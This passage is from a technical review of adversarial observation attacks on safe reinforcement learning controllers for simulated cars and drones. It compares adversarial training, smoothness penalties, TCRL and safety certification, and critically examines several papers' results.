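A policy's cost depended on whether it had been trained against the attack. The six policies trained against MC all stayed below the limit under MC, with costs of at most 3.0, but five of them exceeded it under MR. On Car-Circle, for example, the cost was 1.4 under MC and 9.0 under MR. The computed MC attack used in training only approximates the true one.

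### Why training against MR promises less

A policy that meets the cost limit under the true MR attack cannot become tempting, but a different attack can still make it unsafe. Suppose a vehicle's only weakness is that one false reading near the road edge makes it swerve into a ditch, where it receives no reward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The MR attack never uses this reading because doing so would reduce the reward, so training against MR provides no signal for correcting the mistake.

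An MC attack would show the reading on the first visit to N. Starting from F, the vehicle would earn 1 for its first move and nothing afterwards, while its expected cost would be 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The policy under attack would earn much less reward than the best safe policy, so it would not be tempting, but its cost would be nine times a limit of 1.

The experimental results don't match this ranking. Policies trained against MR had the lower worst cost on four of the six tasks. Those trained against MC did better only on Drone-Circle and, by a negligible margin, on Car-Run. One likely reason is that the cost critic is weak, as described in the previous section, which may make MR the stronger attack in practice. Training against MR also helps more in these tasks because speed or a wider circle increases both reward and cost. It could fail badly on a task with ditches, where dangerous mistakes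 don't increase reward.

The method also worked with FOCOPS. On Car-Circle, training against MR reduced the highest cost under the MAD, MC and MR attacks from 49 to 1.6, with no loss of reward (306, compared with 304 for the undefended policy). The undefended FOCOPS policy's reward was far below the PPO policy's 447, so it probably had more room to become safer without losing reward.

### A later study with the opposite result

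Liu and colleagues released trained policies for their defences. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested these policies again in 2026 with the attack described in the previous section, which learns from recordings of safe behaviour and a stand-in policy. The table gives average costs over 50 episodes at a radius of 0.10.

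| Defence | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, MR | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, MC | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise in training | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, MC | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, MR | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded: almost no reward |

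Here the smoothness penalty reduced the cost on every task, while adversarial training moderately protected the car and seemed to make the drone on DroneRun more dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result, but the two tests differ in several ways.

The most important difference is the attack radius. The car policies had trained at 0.05 and the drone policies at 0.025, but the later test used 0.10 for both. Even perfect adversarial training would not guarantee safety at 0.10, because safety at one radius extends to smaller radii but not to larger ones. A smoothness penalty might carry over better, since a policy whose action changes slowly within the training radius may also change slowly just outside it. Adversarial training does not directly limit how fast the action changes. The study also attacked these policies at 0.05, the car's training radius, but it reports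 their costs only at 0.10.

Liu and colleagues' MC and MR attacks use the policy's own gradients and critics, whereas the later attack uses a stand-in model fitted to recordings of the policy. A low constraint cost under the later attack may therefore mean that the attack transferred badly. The later study checked that its models fitted recordings of defended policies about as well as those of undefended ones, which rules out a worse fit as the cause. But a good fit to unattacked behaviour doesn't show that the stand-in and the controller react alike to false observations.

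The car with the smoothness penalty and MC was probably still unsafe in the 2026 test, but the attack failed to find its weakness. Its cost was 0.8, or 7.5 when the attacker could use the real policy's gradients. In Liu and colleagues' test, the same defence on the same task had a cost of 91 under MC, at half the radius. The 2026 study attacked only one trained policy, but that policy seems unlikely to have been unusually safe. The standard deviation across the five policies in the earlier test was only 17, and it would have been much larger if one of them had been nearly safe.

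The DroneRun result is also weaker evidence against adversarial training than it appears. The undefended drone's cost of 65.6 is an unusually low baseline, because at this radius the attack harmed that drone less than random noise did. When the attack could use the drone's own gradients, it caused a cost of 267. Compared with that figure, the adversarially trained drones' costs of 108 and 210 do not suggest that the defence made matters worse, but they do show that it offered little protection at four times its training radius.

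The study reports that the smoothness penalty lowered reward as well as cost. On DroneRun without an attack, reward fell from 1,137 to 553. A drone that covers half the distance is presumably flying well below the speed limit, so it could be safer because it is slower rather than because it reacts less to false readings. The slow FOCOPS cars in the same study resisted attacks up to a radius of 0.10 without a smoothness penalty.

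Neither study shows that the smoothness penalty protects a policy from an attacker with full access. Liu and colleagues' tests are better evidence of worst-case safety at the training radius, because they gave the attacker more access and used five training seeds. In those tests, adversarial training has a clear advantage. The 2026 tests show that this advantage may matter little if the real sensor error is larger than the designer assumed.

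### Withholding or spoiling the recordings

The attack in the 2026 study needs recordings of safe behaviour, but keeping a robot's recordings secret would not be enough to protect it. Attacks using recordings from undefended policies also worked against the defended ones, causing more cost than random noise in 40 of 54 conditions. Against three of the nine policies trained with MC, MR or random noise, these attacks did more harm at every radius than attacks using the target's own recordings.

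The owner could instead release spoiled recordings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tried adding noise to the observations, adding noise to the actions, and replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. The attacker trained on these recordings and then attacked the undefended robot.

On DroneCircle, adding noise to the recordings reduced the cost the attack caused in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15% and 70% of its value with clean recordings. But the noise also made the recordings useless to honest users, since a policy that learned by imitating them earned at most 387, compared with 740 from clean recordings. On CarCircle, the attack caused between 71% and 125% of its original cost. On DroneRun, the noise made the attack between 2.4 and 25 times as harmful at the two smaller radii. This may be because the noise sometimes made it easier for the attacker's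 constraint model to learn to tell safe states from others. On CarCircle, the model became better at this even as its predictions of the robot's movement got worse.

### Changes that no attacker chose

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Ezgi Korkmaz, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. Korkmaz argues that policies trained against worst-case perturbations can cope less well with natural changes in the input than policies trained in the usual way. If so, preparing a robot for a rare attack could make it worse at handling everyday conditions.

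Many natural changes lie outside the perturbation set. Dusk, for example, can darken every pixel of a camera image by far more than a radius chosen for imperceptible noise. The SA-CMDP guarantee covers only perturbations within the set, so a driving policy can fail at dusk without violating it. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that the policy is safe for evening driving.

A second reply is that a policy can perform worse without becoming less safe. A car that slows down in unfamiliar light earns less reward but may still stay within its cost limit. The objection would matter most if adversarial training raised the cost under natural changes, and whether it does has to be measured separately.

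The closest evidence on cost is mixed. Under random noise within the training radius, adversarially trained policies had an average cost of at most 1.4 on all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks, compared with up to 30 for undefended policies. But random noise is a mild disturbance, and unlike bad weather, it does not push every reading in the same direction for minutes. The drones in the 2026 study had high costs far outside their training radius, which fits the objection, but an attacker chose those errors. A more direct test would measure cost under a constant sensor bias, a slow drift or a change of lighting, at sizes both inside and outside ε.

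### Learning the worst-case cost

Adversarial training depends on the attack the designer uses. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this dependence with temporal-coupled robust constrained reinforcement learning (TCRL). TCRL estimates the worst-case cost without running a particular attacker, using a critic based on the worst-case cost operator described earlier.

To train this critic, the algorithm needs the set of actions that a false observation could trigger. It propagates the whole ball of possible inputs through the policy network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate of the action, then treats every combination of values within these bounds as possible. This estimate is cautious because it may include actions that no single false observation can cause. For example, if one false reading makes a car accelerate in a straight line and another makes it brake and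 turn sharply, the estimate also includes accelerating into a sharp turn.

A Lagrange multiplier then keeps the critic's worst-case estimate below the limit. If the critic were exact, the limit would hold under every attack within the ball.

The printed training target takes the minimum over the next actions, whereas the operator takes the maximum. The appendix proof also uses the minimum, and the appendix describes the estimate from the enlarged set of actions as a lower bound on the worst-case cost. With a maximum, it would be an upper bound, which a safety limit requires. The text may derive from a method for reward, where the worst value is the lowest, and Xu and colleagues cite such work by Liang and colleagues.

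If their program also used the minimum, the critic would estimate the cost of one harmful reading followed by the most harmless ones, and so would underestimate the cost of a continuing attack. The published results don't show whether the program used the minimum. Removing the worst-case cost function raised the cost under Xu and colleagues' linked attack in all four tasks, by between 2.4 and 26, so the function helped. But a critic that accounted for only one harmful reading could also have helped.

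TCRL adds two restrictions on the rewards. One keeps the correlation between rewards at nearby steps low, and the other prevents sudden changes in the spread of recent rewards. Xu and colleagues reason that an attacker could otherwise learn the reward function from the agent's past rewards. The restrictions would not hinder an attacker who already has the critics, as the MC attack assumes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, removing both restrictions lowered the reward under the linked attack by 51 to 155. The cost changed little, and in two tasks it dropped to zero, so the restrictions preserved reward without improving safety.

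The experiments used a ball and a car on the Run and Circle tasks. The comparison policies were trained with no defence, with random noise, or adversarially against MC. The table compares TCRL with adversarial training, listing reward and then cost.

| Task | Method | No attack | MC attack | Linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Adversarial training | 559 / 0.8 | 724 / 8.6 | 522 / 25.3 |
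| | TCRL | 669 / 0.0 | 754 / 15.6 | 709 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | Adversarial training | 1,008 / 0.0 | 1,155 / 4.6 | 962 / 29.3 |
| | TCRL | 1,032 / 0.0 | 1,155 / 6.6 | 1,155 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | Adversarial training | 154 / 3.7 | 114 / 2.7 | 116 / 2.8 |
| | TCRL | 161 / 0.0 | 178 / 7.6 | 177 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | Adversarial training | 762 / 0.0 | 856 / 0.4 | 598 / 0.4 |
| | TCRL | 760 / 0.0 | 862 / 0.7 | 900 / 0.2 |

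In every task, TCRL had the lower cost under the linked attack, by a wide margin for the ball, but the higher cost under MC. Each method did better against the attack closest to its training, much as Liu and colleagues' policies had. If Xu and colleagues used the same limit of 5, TCRL exceeded it under MC in three of the four tasks. A correct worst-case estimate would have covered MC too, so the critic was not accurate enough to act as a guarantee.

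The linked attack is also a mild test of safety, because it gives more weight to reducing reward than to increasing cost. Xu and colleagues did not test the MR attack, which was often the more damaging one in Liu and colleagues' work.

The largest improvement claimed for TCRL, a cost up to 190.77 times lower, comes from Car-Run, where its cost was 0.18, compared with 34.5 for the policy trained on random noise. Adversarial training had a cost of 0.36 in the same test, so in practice it and TCRL were equally safe.

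The reward of 900 in that test is hard to explain. In the same table, the noise-trained car earned 870 under MC with a cost of 59, and the undefended car earned 882 with a cost of 282. Reward on Car-Run grows with speed, so a car that earned 900 should have been travelling at least as fast as these two, yet its cost was close to zero. The other cars may have incurred some of their cost by crossing the side boundaries at a legal speed. But the undefended car, which was trained to go as fast as the limit allowed, earned only 814 without an attack, which suggests that a car earning 900 was speeding. The table may contain an error, and the result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

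### Certifying that a policy stays safe

A certificate proves, under stated assumptions, that no observation attack within a given radius can succeed, whereas a test shows only that the attacks tried have failed. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* aims to find the largest radius at which an attacked policy never enters an unsafe state during a run of fixed length.

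The method assumes that the designer knows the true state during training, but not during operation. This is reasonable when training takes place in a simulator or on a carefully monitored vehicle. In the controller, a predictor learns to estimate the true state from a camera image or other raw observation, and a policy chooses an action from the estimate. Because the predicted state has a physical meaning, engineers can see whether a failure began with a wrong estimate or a bad decision.

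To check a given radius ε, the algorithm works forward from a known starting state.

1. It computes a range that contains every state estimate an attacker could cause by altering the observation within ε.
2. It computes a lowest and a highest value for each action over that range. Any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest value can't be the policy's choice, so the algorithm discards it.
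3. It simulates each remaining action in the true state.
4. It repeats the process from every resulting state until the end of the run.

If none of these paths enters an unsafe state, the radius is safe. The algorithm tries a list of radii and reports a value guaranteed not to exceed the true safe radius.

For example, suppose the value is between 3.0 and 3.6 for going forward, between 3.4 and 3.9 for going back, and between 2.0 and 3.1 for stopping. Stopping is always worse than going back, so no attack can make the policy stop. Going forward and going back both remain possible because their ranges overlap, so the algorithm has to follow both.

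The paper computes the ranges with existing techniques. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it can use α,β-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. Under ℓ2, it uses median smoothing, which adds random noise to the observation many times and takes the median of the resulting estimates. Bounding the predictor and the policy separately makes the calculation easier but also more cautious, because the range may include estimates that no attack could produce.

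If an attacker can make the cautious vehicle on the road mistake any state for a neighbouring one, the vehicle may go forward in N. One path then reaches D on the second step, so the certificate fails. If instead the sensor is always correct in N and D, and the attacker can only make F look like N, the vehicle may go forward or back in F but always goes back in N. Every path then stays in F and N, so the vehicle is safe for a run of any length.

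The road has so few states that many paths reach the same one, and the algorithm can merge them. A vehicle with continuous positions seldom returns to exactly the same state. Without merging, a 20-step run with three possible actions per step has about 3.5 billion paths. Policies whose action the attacker can rarely change take much less computation to certify, so training and certification belong together. The paper compares ways of combining them and reports that the best balance came from training the predictor on true states while also training the whole controller against attacks.

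### From avoiding danger to limiting cost

This certificate is stricter than the cost limit in an SA-CMDP. It requires that the policy never enter an unsafe state, which means zero cost, whereas a cost limit allows some violations. No such certificate could cover the best road policy for κ = 1 at any radius, because that policy sometimes chooses to enter D.

Randomness in the environment causes a similar difficulty. The paper assumes that each action has only one possible result. If the cautious vehicle slid into D on 1% of its attempts to go back, a certificate covering every possible outcome would fail, even though the vehicle's expected cost without false readings would be only 0.047.

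The same approach could certify a cost limit if the transition probabilities were known. The calculation would add up the expected cost of the worst remaining action at each step, instead of searching for any path to danger. It would apply the worst-case cost operator to a set guaranteed to contain every action the attack could cause, rather than to the exact set, so the result would be an upper limit on the true worst-case cost. TCRL also combines such sets with the worst-case cost operator, but its cost values are estimates because a neural network learns them from sampled runs.

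The number of steps the calculation must cover would be a problem. If it stops after T steps, it has to allow for a violation at every later step, which adds γ^T·C_m/(1−γ) to the cost bound. With γ = 0.9 and C_m = 1, this remainder falls below 0.05 after 51 steps. With the γ = 0.995 that Liu and colleagues used, it takes 1,655 steps. A designer who only needs a bound for one episode of fixed length can leave out the remainder, but the calculation would still have to cover 100 to 300 steps for episodes as long as Liu and colleagues'.

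Methods that certify reward could also be used to certify cost. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* describes earlier work that guarantees a lower bound on total reward under attack, and argues that this does not establish safety. This is true when the reward combines safety with speed and efficiency. In a constrained problem, the cost is a separate signal, so a designer could give such a method the negative of the cost as its reward. A guarantee that this total stays above −5 would then guarantee that the total cost stays below 5.
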